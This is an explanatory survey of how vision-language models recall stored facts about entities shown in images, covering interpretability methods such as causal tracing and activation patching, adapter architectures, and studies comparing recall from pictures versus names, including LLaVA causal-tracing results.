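# How vision-language models recall facts about entities shown in images

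## How language models recall a fact and how images enter them

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes images and text as input and produces text. Most VLMs consist of a vision encoder, which turns an image into a list of vectors, joined to a language model that was first trained on text alone. That text-only model is called the VLM's backbone. If a user shows a VLM a photograph of the Space Needle and asks which city the building is in, it can answer "Seattle" even though neither name appears in the photograph or the question. The model identifies the building from the photograph, but the building's location comes from the model's weights. An answer that comes from the weights and not from the prompt is called a parametric answer.

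Since about 2022, researchers have built a fairly detailed account of how a language model produces parametric answers when the question names its subject in words. Methods that correct a wrong fact inside a trained model use this account to choose which weights to change, so it matters whether the account also holds for a pictured entity, a subject that the question shows instead of naming.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

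A tokenizer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the language model looks up a vector for each one. For example, "Space Needle" becomes the three tokens "Space", "Need" and "le". The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. GPT-2 XL, the 1.5-billion-parameter model that researchers used for much of the early work, has 48. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the last token of the prompt, called the answer position, into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. It then turns those scores into probabilities for the next token.

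Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions. It consists of many heads that run in parallel, and each head computes how much every position should draw from every position before it. No position can draw on anything that comes later in the text. The MLP layer (a multilayer perceptron, here a small two-layer network) works on one position at a time and moves nothing sideways. Neither part overwrites the vector it receives. Each adds its output to it, so that the vector at position $i$ after layer $l$ is

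$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

where $a$ is the contribution from attention and $m$ the contribution from the MLP layer. This running sum is the residual stream. The arrangement suits experiments, because a researcher can delete or swap one term and let the rest of the model run on as before. It also means that whatever the answer position holds about the Space Needle must have arrived there through attention.

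### Four ways to look inside

In activation patching, a researcher runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and stores its internal vectors, then runs "The Colosseum is in" twice, the second time replacing one vector with its counterpart from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer changes from "Rome" to "Paris", that vector carries enough information to determine the answer. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, advise measuring the result by the difference between the two answers' logits, because probability can hide components that make the right answer less likely. The choice of prompts affects what the method can find. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) notes that swapping Angela Merkel for Joe Biden reveals the components that distinguish the two but misses any that respond to political leaders in general. Patching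 every component in turn is slow, so some researchers use a gradient-based estimate called attribution patching instead.

Causal tracing with noise needs no second prompt. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues add random noise to the embeddings of the subject tokens so that the model can no longer identify the subject. They then restore clean vectors one place at a time and measure how much of the correct answer's probability returns. In an example from *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), noise lowers the probability of "Seattle" after "The Space Needle is in the city of" from 0.923 to 0.001. The noise is a drawback because with slightly less of it the model can sometimes recover the answer unaided, and because Zhang and Nanda present tentative evidence that it puts the model into states that ordinary text never produces. Researchers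 also tend to restore several neighbouring layers at once, often five or ten, which makes the location less precise.

Attention knockout tests whether information travels along a given path. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) set the attention scores between two chosen positions to minus infinity, which gives that connection zero weight, and measure how much the probability of the right answer falls. A large fall shows that information needed for the answer moved along that connection in the blocked layers. The test does not show what that information was, and it can miss information that crossed in an earlier layer. To reduce this second problem, they block a window of nine layers in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model with 28 layers.

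The logit lens takes a vector from an intermediate layer, converts it into vocabulary scores as the model does with its final vector, and lists the top tokens. At layer 40 of GPT-2 XL, the top tokens for the vector at the end of "Iron Man" include "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". *Summing Up the Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) applies the same idea to the outputs of single attention heads. The results are approximate, and least accurate in the early layers. A high-ranking token also doesn't show that later layers use that information, and the lens can miss a fact that the vector encodes in a form the output step cannot convert into words.

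### From "Space Needle" to "Seattle"

In "The Space Needle is in the city of", "le" is the last token of the name, so it is the only one in the name that can draw on all of it. Early attention layers bring information from "Space" and "Need" to its position. MLP layers then add stored attributes of the subject to the vector there, a stage called enrichment. This stage cannot select the attribute needed to complete the sentence, because "le" comes before "is in the city of". The layers therefore add Seattle along with whatever else the weights associate with the tower.

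Meng and colleagues found this stage by causal tracing on 1,000 factual statements in GPT-2 XL. Adding noise to the subject lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the original hidden vector at the last subject token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. When they restored MLP and attention layers separately at that token, the effect peaked at 6.6 points for MLP layers and 1.6 for attention. They proposed that the middle MLP layers act as a key-value memory, in which the first weight matrix matches the subject and the second writes out the associated facts, and tested this by rewriting the weights of one such layer.

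To test what the enriched vector contains, Geva and colleagues collected the less common words from Wikipedia paragraphs about each subject. They then projected the vector onto the vocabulary and measured the share of its top 50 tokens that were in this set. At the last subject token, the share rose through the layers to nearly 50% in both GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. The plain average of the subject's token embeddings in GPT-2 XL gave only 4.1%, so the embeddings of the name alone do not explain the result. Switching off the early MLP updates at that position, ten layers at a time, lowered the share by about 88%. Switching off the early attention updates in the same way lowered it by less than 30%.

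The rest of the prompt supplies the relation, here "is in the city of". Blocking attention from the answer position to the non-subject tokens reduced the right answer's probability by 35% to 45%, and it had this effect in earlier layers than blocking attention to the subject did. Geva and colleagues take this order to mean that the answer position first picks up the relation and then uses it to query the subject. In the example, the vector at "of" would encode something like a request for a city.

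Extraction is the last stage. Blocking attention in the middle and upper layers from the answer position to the subject tokens lowered the right answer's probability by up to 60%. In 68.2% of the GPT-2 XL queries, the final answer was the top token in at least one attention layer's contribution to the answer position. Just before that, the answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's vector, so attention does more here than copy the subject's top-ranked token. The other queries showed no such event, and the sample included only questions the models answered correctly.

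### What later work has changed

The outline of enrichment, relation and extraction has held up better than details such as the sharp peak in the middle MLP layers. Zhang and Nanda repeated the GPT-2 XL measurement on 145 pairs of matched prompts, replacing the subject with another real one instead of adding noise, and the peak around layer 16 became two to five times weaker. They do not call the noise result an illusion, and they found arithmetic tasks in which replacement gave sharper results. Still, a claim about where a model stores facts should not rest on a noise trace alone.

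Extraction has turned out to be less tidy than a single query and a single reply. Chughtai and colleagues, working mainly on Pythia-2.8b with a small set of facts that they wrote by hand, found several mechanisms whose outputs add up at the answer position:

- Subject heads attend to the subject and bring over its attributes whether or not the question asks for them. One still promotes "basketball" on the prompt "Michael Jordan is from the country of".
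- Relation heads attend to the relation and promote many answers of the right type, such as a range of countries, with little regard to the subject.
- Mixed heads attend to both and do both jobs.
- MLP layers at the answer position raise the whole class of fitting answers.

None of these is reliable by itself. The model produces the right answer because it is the only candidate that all of them support. A model can therefore produce an answer of the right type with hardly any information about the subject, which matters for images because they may not convey the subject clearly.

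The claim that MLP layers store facts has been challenged the most. Geva and colleagues had already found evidence against it in GPT-2 XL, where an attention head encoded the link from subject to attribute in its own weights in 30.2% of extraction events. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, then ran causal tracing and knockout on 17 models. Results for the GPT models and most of the LLaMA models supported the MLP claim. In models built on Qwen, the Alibaba family that also supplies the backbone of the Qwen-VL models, the earliest attention layers contributed heavily. However, the tests gave conflicting results. Severing the most influential attention layer in Qwen-2.5-1.5B reduced the measured effect by only 8.25%, compared with 83.55% for the MLP layer. The evidence for attention comes from the restoration test and from a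 knockout of several layers at once.

The Qwen result could also reflect the model assembling a name from its pieces. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) reports a similar early attention effect at the last subject token in GPT-J and attributes it to this assembly, with little role in recalling facts about the named entity. Knocking out early attention at that token would disrupt either process, so the Qwen result does not clearly distinguish between them. The distinction matters for a VLM because it must assemble an entity in an image from many positions.

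Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, go further and argue that no single layer or block of layers holds a given fact. For 2,000 prompts in each of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, they searched for the smallest set of layers that the subject's vector must pass through, feeding the skipped layers with activations from a prompt about a different subject. The sets averaged 5.91 steps in Llama and 7.97 in Qwen, counting the embedding. In 33.1% of the Llama cases and 78.6% of the Qwen cases, the set skipped at least one layer between its first and last. For about four facts in five, they found a second, deeper set of layers that gave the same answer. They acknowledge that it is an open question whether a model uses the second set in an undisturbed run. They suggest that this spread across layers may explain why the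 best layers for editing a fact are often not the ones that tracing identifies.

The answer position can also take information directly from tokens outside the subject. Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026), in *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, studied prompts whose answer depends on a date, such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for". In four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, the year changed the vector at the subject's last token, and from the middle layers onward the answer position also attended directly to the year. The two contributions added up, and most queries used both.

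### How images enter the model

The most common way to add vision to a trained language model is to connect it to a separately trained vision encoder through an adapter, a small trainable module that converts the encoder's output into vectors the language model can process. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) introduced the standard example, LLaVA. Its encoder, CLIP, turns the image into a set of feature vectors $Z_v$, and a trainable matrix $W$ maps them to $H_v = W \cdot Z_v$, which has the same dimension as the language model's word embeddings. These image tokens are placed before the question in the sequence, and every layer processes them the same way it processes text tokens.

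LLaVA-1.5, from *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), replaces the matrix with a two-layer MLP and raises the image size to 336 by 336 pixels. This MLP is part of the adapter and separate from the MLP layers inside the language model. The encoder divides the image into a 24 by 24 grid of patches, which gives 576 image tokens. The number of image tokens varies widely among other models. *Visual Funnel* (2025) reports 32 learned query tokens for InstructBLIP, *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026) reports 256 tokens for InternVL3.5 in its single-view setting, and *Don't Ask the LLM* (2026) reports up to 2,880 for LLaVA-NeXT.

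An adapter gives image vectors the size the language model expects, but the vectors still don't resemble those of words. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) describes adapters of about 50 million parameters attached to text-only models with fixed weights. In these models, the image vectors start nearly at right angles to the text vectors and merge with them only gradually across the layers. The early layers, where enrichment happens for text, therefore receive input unlike any they were trained on.

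Cross-attention keeps the image out of the token sequence. *Flamingo* (2022), a DeepMind model, freezes the language model's blocks and inserts new layers between them where text positions attend to a separate set of image vectors. Each new layer has a gate that starts closed, so before training the combined system gives the same outputs as the original language model. Because the residual stream has no image tokens, patching and blocking experiments would have to target the inserted layers instead.

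The third approach trains a single model on images and text together from the start. *MoMa* (2024) describes one version, Chameleon, which converts a 512 by 512 image into 1,024 discrete tokens from a codebook of 8,192 and learns to predict both image and text tokens. *More Than Seeing* (2026) describes another version, in which image patches enter as continuous vectors interleaved with the text and only the text tokens count toward the training loss. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) reports a growing shift toward such early fusion and names Llama 4 and Gemini as examples, while *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (2026) still classes most VLMs as adapter designs. A jointly trained model has no text-only backbone for comparison, so it is harder to tell which of its recall machinery came from language.

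### Why a pictured entity is a hard case

VLMs answer less accurately about pictured entities than about named ones, and the account of text recall may explain why. When a photograph of the Space Needle accompanies the question "In which city is this building?", the words for the subject, "this building", are the same as for any other building, so the MLP layers that match a name to its attributes have no name to match at those words. The phrase "in which city" still pushes the answer toward cities, as it would in a text prompt, so a model that fails to recognise the tower can reply with a plausible wrong city, or with the right one by luck.

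The information that distinguishes the Space Needle is spread over the image tokens, of which LLaVA-1.5 has 576. Some cover the tower and others the sky, and none has the role that "le" has in the text prompt. The last image token corresponds to the bottom right corner of the picture. It can draw on all the others, but its position doesn't make it a natural place to collect an identity. An experimenter who wants to patch "the subject" therefore first has to decide which of these positions count as the subject.

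Timing may be a bigger obstacle than position. Hochman and colleagues found that for named entities the attribute is complete at the subject's tokens by layer 4.61 on average in Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, and by layer 7.97 in Qwen3 8B, which has 36. With an image, the model must identify the entity and then recall the fact about it in one pass, which is known as the two-hop problem. If the model doesn't work out which building the image shows until the middle layers, the early MLP layers that would have added "Seattle" have already run, and they don't run again before the answer begins.

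The text experiments don't settle how severe this problem is, for two reasons. Hochman and colleagues found deeper backup routes that finish on average around layer 14 in Llama and 18 in Qwen. These would leave some room for a late identification, provided that the model can use them without an experimenter's help. It is also unclear whether the model has to identify the entity explicitly at all. When Hochman and colleagues tried to decode the entity's full name from the subject's vector at the layers each fact had passed through, they succeeded for only 12.9% of the facts in Llama and 9.1% in Qwen, though their method may have missed some names. If text recall often works without a readable name, a VLM might also get from a tower's appearance to "Seattle" without one.

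## Answers about entities shown in images and entities named in text

Suppose a VLM sees a photograph of the Space Needle and answers "Toronto" to the question "In which city is this building?" Any of three failures could explain this answer. In a recognition failure, the model mistakes the tower for another one, such as the CN Tower. In a knowledge failure, the backbone never learned where the Space Needle stands, so the model lacks the fact whether the question shows the tower or names it. In a recall failure, the model recognizes the tower and answers "Seattle" when the question names it, but gives a wrong answer when shown the photograph. Recall failures bear most directly on whether a picture triggers the same recall steps as a name.

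Ordinary benchmarks don't distinguish between failing to recognise an entity and failing to recall facts about it. *Tanawpamana* (De Leon, Ouchi and Sakti, 2026) tested seven VLMs on 499 heritage sites in the Philippines, asking which of four parts of the country each site is in, once with the site's name and once with a photograph. The models did worse with the photographs. Either kind of failure would produce this result, so the comparison can't separate the two.

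### Removing the other causes of error

In *Can VLMs Recall Factual Associations From Visual References?*, Ashok, Chaubey and colleagues (2025) built a test meant to isolate recall failures. The entities come from three image collections: CIFAR100 (everyday things such as beetles and trains), Food101 (dishes such as baklava) and Landmarks (places such as Stonehenge). The team used a language model, Llama 3.1 8B, to write short questions and answers about each entity, partly from its Wikipedia article, and dropped any question that Llama answered wrongly or judged to have several right answers. Three members of the team checked a sample of 99 questions and found about 90% of the answers correct, though their agreement was only slight on the CIFAR100 questions.

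Every question has two wordings, one that names the entity and one that refers only to the image. A fourth dataset uses MNIST's handwritten digits and tests arithmetic instead of facts, so "5 + 17 =" becomes "the digit in the image + 17 =". The image is either a picture of the entity or uninformative. For the uninformative case, Ashok and colleagues ran the model on a black image, a white image, random noise and an empty image input, and took the most common answer.

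They then filtered the questions separately for each model. A question stays in the test only if it meets three conditions:

- The model correctly identifies the entity when asked what the picture shows. This removes recognition failures.
- The model answers the named question correctly while it also sees the picture. This removes missing knowledge.
- The model fails the unnamed question when the image is uninformative. This removes questions that it can guess from the wording.

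Without the last filter, a lucky guess prompted by a phrase like "in which city" would look like recall.

The filters left an average of about 790 questions for each pairing of model and dataset, but InstructBLIP with a 7-billion-parameter backbone kept only 73 on CIFAR100 and none on Landmarks. Ashok and colleagues excluded pairings with fewer than 100 questions, so InstructBLIP's scores cover only the datasets where it could name enough of the entities.

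### How much a picture costs

Ashok and colleagues compared two conditions on the remaining questions. In the text condition, the model receives the version of the question that names the entity, along with an uninformative image. In the image condition, it receives the version that doesn't name the entity, along with a picture of it.

The seven models tested were LLaVA with three different backbones, InstructBLIP with two, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. On average, they answered 84.70% of questions correctly when the entity was named in text and 42.05% when it was shown in an image. An answer counted as correct if it contained the reference answer or was contained in it. Requiring an exact match lowered these figures to 52.87% and 23.85%, leaving the ratio much the same. Every model was less accurate with images on every dataset reported, though larger models in a family sometimes lost slightly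 less accuracy.

The largest gap was on MNIST, with 98.66% in the text condition and 31.28% in the image condition. Handwritten digits are very easy to recognise, and the filters had already confirmed that the models could read them and do the sums. The models still usually failed when they had to take the digit from the image and use it in the sum. The problem seems to be wider than fact recall, since the MNIST questions require arithmetic and not a stored attribute. Some of the loss may come from the unusual phrase "the digit in the image + 17 =", which the design does not control for.

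A similar doubt applies to the other datasets. The second filter selects questions that the model answered correctly when the entity was named, and the text condition repeats that wording with a different image. The image condition uses wording that the filter did not test. Language models are sensitive to phrasing, so the model would probably get some questions wrong after any rewording, even one that kept the name. Showing the entity instead of naming it may therefore lower accuracy somewhat less than the halving suggests, though rewording alone seems unlikely to explain a gap of 42 points.

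### Signs of a failed recall inside the model

Ashok and colleagues examined LLaVA with a 32-layer Vicuna-7B backbone to see what differs inside the model when recall fails. They gave each question four answer options, so they could tell from the first token of the answer, a letter, whether the model was right. They applied the logit lens at the answer position and tracked the probability of the letter the model eventually chose.

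When the model answered correctly from the picture, this probability began to rise earlier and ended higher. Most of the rise occurred in layers 15 to 25. Answers that gained most of their probability after layer 25 were often wrong. Ashok and colleagues associate layers 15 to 25 with storing facts, but the measurement doesn't establish that. It covers only the answer position, where a rise in probability could mean that the model is extracting a fact or simply choosing among four letters.

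A second comparison used the same question with the picture alone and with both the picture and the name, and measured how similar the vectors at the answer position were in the two runs. The vectors diverged more when the model failed on the picture alone than when it succeeded, and this difference was large by the last layers. This fits the idea that a failed run lacks information that the name would have supplied, although it doesn't show at which layer or token the information went missing.

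A linear probe can detect this difference. Ashok and colleagues trained probes on the vector at the answer position after layer 20 to predict whether the model would answer wrongly from the picture. They compared the probes with always guessing the more common outcome and with a threshold on perplexity, a measure of how improbable the answer was under the model's predictions.

| Method | Landmarks | Food101 | CIFAR100 | MNIST | OKVQA |
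|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 92.55% | 94.61% | 98.07% | 99.34% | 64.32% |
| Perplexity threshold | 68.32% | 67.66% | 64.98% | 54.97% | 60.16% |
| Always the more common outcome | 52.80% | 66.47% | 64.01% | 81.46% | 51.34% |

The paper's claim of over 92% accuracy covers the first four datasets. OKVQA is a separate benchmark of questions that need everyday knowledge about a photograph, and its questions had not been filtered for recognition or missing knowledge. On OKVQA, a probe trained on the CIFAR100, Food101 and Landmarks questions beat perplexity by only about four points. The practical benefit is also smaller than the abstract implies. The abstract reports that the probes let a system answer 7.87% more questions in absolute terms, but that number is an average of relative gains over the perplexity method. The average gain is 3.8 percentage points, and the gain on OKVQA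 is about 1 point.

### Newer models and unfiltered errors

The five open models in this experiment follow designs from 2023, and the two GPT-4o models date from 2024. Some later models may not have the same weakness. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) reports that models trained on images and text from the start, and adapter models with very heavy multimodal training, don't lose recall the way LLaVA-style models do. Two studies from 2026 tested more recent models and sorted their errors by cause, keeping recognition failures and missing knowledge instead of filtering them out.

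Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, tested Gemma-3-12B, Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B on two sets of questions. The first, PopVQA, covers celebrities, landmarks, logos and paintings, and the second covers plant and animal species from the iNaturalist collection. They dropped every question that any of the four models could answer with a blank white image, which left 4,863 PopVQA questions and 2,116 species questions.

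For each remaining question, they checked whether the model recognised the entity by asking questions such as "Is the plant in the image [plant name]?" The model had to answer yes to the right name and no to three wrong names of the same kind. If it failed, they labelled the question "unknown entity". If it passed, they asked the original question. After a wrong answer, they asked again with the entity's name in the question and the image still present. They labelled the error an "unrecallable fact" if it disappeared and an "unknown fact" if it persisted.

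| Outcome | PopVQA | iNaturalist |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown entity | 9.2–22.7% | 6.4–26.4% |
| Unrecallable fact | 14.4–21.0% | 13.0–21.3% |
| Unknown fact | 36.8–37.7% | 50.7–63.8% |

Each range gives the lowest and highest values among the four models. The models answered the remaining questions correctly, at most 34.9% of questions on PopVQA and 20.8% on iNaturalist. Recall failures persist in models from 2024 and 2025, on roughly one in eight to one in five questions. On PopVQA, naming the entity corrected 28% to 36% of the errors that followed a successful recognition check. Most of these errors remained, so comparing accuracy with and without names would still explain little about why these models fail.

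Vo and colleagues caution that the labels describe behaviour under their tests and don't prove whether the weights hold a given fact. They also trained probes to predict the labels before the model began to answer, with less promising results than the earlier probes. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, where random guessing scores about the share of positive cases. Among recognised entities, the best probe for separating correct answers from errors scored 62.7, against 29.6 for random guessing. The best probe for separating unrecallable from unknown facts scored 53.5, against 49.8. The model's internal state before it answers therefore partly predicts errors, but barely predicts whether giving the name would fix them.

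Min, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Find the Clue, Not the Scene*, reached a different conclusion about where models fail. They tested Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma-4-12B, Qwen3.8-27B and Muse Glimmer 30B on the 1,257 test questions of ViQuAE, a benchmark that asks for facts about an entity identified only by its picture. These are "thinking" models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. Another language model, GPT-6 Luna, read each wrong answer and its reasoning and judged whether the model had mistaken the entity for another.

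On average, 76.3% of the wrong answers were recognition failures of this kind. When Min and colleagues replaced the picture with the entity's name, the models answered 84.9% of these correctly, which is about 65% of all the wrong answers. They did not run the same check on the other 23.7%, where the model had identified the entity but still answered wrongly, and this is where recall failures would be. The models' answers also vary somewhat at random, so asking the same question again would have corrected some of the errors too.

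Min and colleagues then tested what helps a model recognise an entity. They asked only for the entity's name, using 1,610 ViQuAE images from outside the test set and 2,446 images from PopVQA. They kept the questions that a model had answered correctly in one to seven of eight attempts, so the model could name the entity at least some of the time. They took one line of reasoning that had ended in a wrong name, inserted a sentence just before that name first appeared, and let the model continue from there eight times.

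The inserted sentence either described the image in general terms or gave a clue, a visible detail that points to the entity. In one painting, the clue was a pair of keys beside a seated man, which identify him as Saint Peter. Clues raised the share of correct names by 13.3 points over inserting nothing, while descriptions raised it by 2.1. When the sentence was inserted after the wrong name, clues still raised the share by 7.2 points, but descriptions lowered it by 0.7.

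The design favors clues, because Min and colleagues kept only those from which GPT-6 Luna could name the entity without seeing the image. The result still shows that recognition can depend on recall. For example, the link between keys and Saint Peter is a fact stored in the weights, and a model that sees the keys but doesn't retrieve the link will misidentify the man.

They then trained two Qwen3.5 models to mention such clues, using only naming questions about entities that appear in none of the tests. Accuracy on ViQuAE's factual questions rose from 44.6% to 47.9% for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 55.9% to 58.3% for the 9-billion-parameter one. Better recognition therefore led to slightly better factual answers.

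### One question under three schemes

The studies place the same behaviour in different categories. The table follows the Space Needle question through each of them.

| What the model does with the photograph | Ashok and colleagues | Vo and colleagues | Min and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls it the CN Tower, rejects the name "Space Needle", answers "Toronto" | Question removed | Unknown entity | Recognition failure |
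| Calls it the CN Tower, accepts "Space Needle" when offered it, answers "Toronto", but "Seattle" once the question names the tower | Question removed | Unrecallable fact | Recognition failure |
| Calls it the Space Needle, answers "Toronto", but "Seattle" once the question names the tower | Question kept, image answer wrong | Unrecallable fact | Error after recognition |
| Calls it the Space Needle and answers "Toronto" even when the question names it | Question removed | Unknown fact | Error after recognition |
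| Answers "Seattle", and does so for a blank image too | Question removed | Question removed | Correct answer |

The results of Ashok and colleagues and those of Min and colleagues are compatible because their tests filter questions differently. One test excludes the questions on which a model misidentifies the entity, and in the other, which keeps them, they account for most of the errors. A model can recognise too few entities and also fail to recall facts about many of those it does recognise.

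Vo and colleagues also kept recognition failures in their data, so filtering doesn't explain why they found that most errors came after recognition. One possible reason, shown in the second row of the table, is that their check supplies the right name and asks the model to confirm it, which is easier than producing the name. Their four models passed this check for 73.6% to 93.6% of the questions, depending on the model and dataset. Qwen3.5-9B, a newer model, named the entity correctly in only 41.6% of the ViQuAE test images. The images differ, so the comparison is rough, but some of the errors that Vo and colleagues place after recognition would probably count as recognition failures if the model had to find the name itself.

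Vo and colleagues acknowledge that a model can pass their recognition check while identifying the entity too coarsely to answer a question about it. In one of their examples, a model confirmed that a picture showed a pale tussock moth, which their data lists as native to Europe and Asia, but gave the East Coast of North America as its origin. The model may have failed to recall the fact, or it may have answered about an American species. Their questions are also hard, such as one about the height range of a sweet cherry tree, which would raise the share of unknown facts whatever the recognition test.

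Naming an entity on request isn't a perfect test either. Qwen3.5-9B answered 55.9% of ViQuAE's factual questions correctly but could name the entity in only 41.6% of the same images. So for at least one question in seven, it gave the right fact about an entity it had failed to name. Some of these answers may be guesses, since Min and colleagues kept questions that a model could answer without the picture. Others may come from a partial identification that was enough to answer the question. This would fit the finding that, for entities named in text, the full name can rarely be read from the vectors that carry a fact.

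Once a thinking model has written "this is the Space Needle" in its reasoning, it can use that name to recall facts about the landmark, as it would if the question had named the tower. This avoids the two-hop problem, so the low share of errors after recognition in these models is weak evidence that image tokens alone can trigger recall.

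## Causal tracing of visual questions in LLaVA

Accuracy tests can show that a VLM knows a fact but fails to recall it from a picture, though not which layers or tokens should have supplied it. Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to investigate this for text. In *Towards Vision-Language Mechanistic Interpretability*, Palit and colleagues (2023) adapted the procedure to BLIP, a VLM that brings in the image through cross-attention, and found that later layers mattered at all token positions.

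In the June 2024 preprint *Understanding Information Storage and Transfer in Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Basu, Grayson and colleagues extended causal tracing to models that put image tokens in the same sequence as the text. They studied LLaVA-7B and multimodal Phi-2, which is built on the small text-only model Phi-2, and concluded that these models retrieve facts from earlier MLP layers than text-only models do. Their measurements support a narrower claim, because the experiment corrupts the words of the question and leaves the image intact.

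### Pointing phrases and the VQA-Constraints questions

Basu and colleagues represented the subject with the words in the question that refer to the picture, such as "this building" in "Which city is this building located in?", rather than with the image tokens. They call such a phrase a visual constraint, because a correct answer has to fit the entity it refers to. A question can also contain a text constraint, which narrows the answer without referring to the picture. If the picture shows Christopher Nolan and the question asks for a movie "directed by this director in 2006", "this director" is the visual constraint and "2006" is the text constraint.

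They assembled a set of questions called VQA-Constraints, in which every question has its constraints marked. It has three parts:

| Part | Questions | Origin | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| OK-VQA | about 5,000 | Test set of an existing benchmark on everyday knowledge | "What flavor is this pastry?" |
| Multimodal Movies | about 1,500 | Text questions about film directors, with photographs added | "Name a movie directed by this director?" |
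| Multimodal Known | about 1,200 | The factual statements of Meng and colleagues, with a pointing phrase in place of the name and a picture added | "This building is located in which city?" |

The paper gives the total as 9,700, but these parts add up to about 7,700, and another 650 questions with both kinds of constraint don't close the gap. For OK-VQA and Multimodal Known, the team marked 100 questions in each by hand, had GPT-4 mark the rest, and then checked and corrected the results. They found the added photographs through Bing and checked those too.

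The parts test somewhat different things. A question such as "What sport can you use this for?" requires knowledge about a type of object, so the model doesn't have to identify a particular entity. Multimodal Known is closest to the Space Needle example, and Basu and colleagues used it to compare LLaVA with its text-only counterpart.

### Why noise failed

Basu and colleagues began with the procedure used for text. They added noise to the embeddings of all the image tokens and the pointing phrase, then restored clean activations. Restoring MLP or attention layers did not recover the answer, even when they restored ten layers at a time.

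Slides for a talk on *Understanding Knowledge Storage and Transfer in Multimodal Language Models* (2024) suggest that the noise covered too many tokens. A text experiment typically disturbs two to four tokens, but here the noise covered the pointing phrase plus 576 image tokens in LLaVA, or 729 in multimodal Phi-2. Restoring the vector at one position leaves hundreds of noisy image tokens that later layers can still read from.

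Li, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Tracing of Object Representations in Large Vision Language Models*, added noise to the image before the vision encoder processed it. They also restored whole groups of tokens at once, such as all those covering a given object. Restoration had clear effects in LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen-VL-Chat on 500 photographs with questions of the form "Is there a dog in the image?". These questions require no stored fact, so it is unclear whether the type of noise, the grouping or the easier task explains why noise worked here.

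### Replacing the phrase

Basu and colleagues' solution was to leave the image tokens alone and change the pointing phrase. For a photograph of the Space Needle, the procedure has three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model sees the photograph and the question "Which city is this building located in?" The experimenter records the probability of "Seattle" and stores the activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the model sees the same photograph, but "Taj Mahal" replaces "this building". The model no longer needs the photograph to answer, and the probability of "Seattle" should be close to zero.
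3. In the restored run, the model receives the corrupted question again, but the experimenter overwrites the output of one MLP or attention layer at one token position with its stored value from the clean run. They repeat this for every layer and position.

For an answer $O$, token position $k$ and layer $l$, the indirect effect is the gain in probability over the corrupted run:

$$\mathrm{IE}_{k,l} = P_{\text{restored}}(O)_{k,l} - P_{\text{corrupted}}(O)$$

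The table below uses invented probabilities to show how this works.

| Run | Probability of "Seattle" | Indirect effect |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.90 | |
| Corrupted | 0.01 | |
| Output of MLP layer 2 restored at the end of the phrase | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Output of MLP layer 20 restored at the same position | 0.02 | 0.01 |

With these numbers, the experimenter would call layer 2 causal and layer 20 not causal. In a real example from the paper, the photograph shows Vinson Massif, a mountain in Antarctica. The probability of "Antarctica" was 0.86 in the clean run and 0.003 after "Paris city" replaced "this place".

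If restoring a single layer has no effect, the experimenter can restore several adjacent layers together, as in the text experiments. The number of layers restored together is the window size.

The method resembles Zhang and Nanda's name swaps, since both runs contain ordinary words. Here, however, a name replaces a phrase that refers to the picture, so the runs differ in which building the question is about and in whether the model needs the picture.

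### Measuring what attention carries

Tracing identifies layers that affect the answer, but it doesn't show how information reaches them or leaves them. For that, Basu and colleagues calculated attention contributions, which measure how much one token adds to the vector at another. The contribution from token $j$ to token $i$ in layer $l$ is

$$a_{ij}^{(l)} = \sum_{n=1}^{N} A_{ij}^{(l,n)}\, h_j^{(l-1)}\, W_V^{(l,n)}\, W_O^{(l,n)}$$

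Here $N$ is the number of attention heads, $A_{ij}^{(l,n)}$ is the weight that head $n$ gives to token $j$, and $h_j^{(l-1)}$ is the vector at token $j$ after the previous layer. The matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what the head copies from that vector. The score is the length of the resulting vector.

This score can rank image tokens differently than attention weight does. In another invented example, a head gives one image token a weight of 0.05 and another a weight of 0.02. If the vectors it copies from them have lengths 10 and 40, their contributions have lengths 0.5 and 0.8, so the token with less attention contributes more.

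They applied the measure to the connections from each image token to the last token of the pointing phrase, and from that token to the answer position. Unlike causal tracing or attention knockout, the measure involves no intervention, so a large contribution shows that attention moved information, but not that the answer depended on it.

### Results for LLaVA and multimodal Phi-2

In LLaVA-7B, restoring early MLP layers at the pointing phrase recovered the answer. For comparison, Basu and colleagues applied the replacement method to Vicuna-7B, a text-only model with the same backbone, using the original text version of the Known questions.

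| | LLaVA-7B, pictured entity | Vicuna-7B, named entity |
|---|---|---|
| MLP layers with a strong effect | 1–4 | 4–7 |
| Smallest window with a clear effect | 1 layer | 5 layers |
| Highest restored probability | 0.86 | 0.39 |

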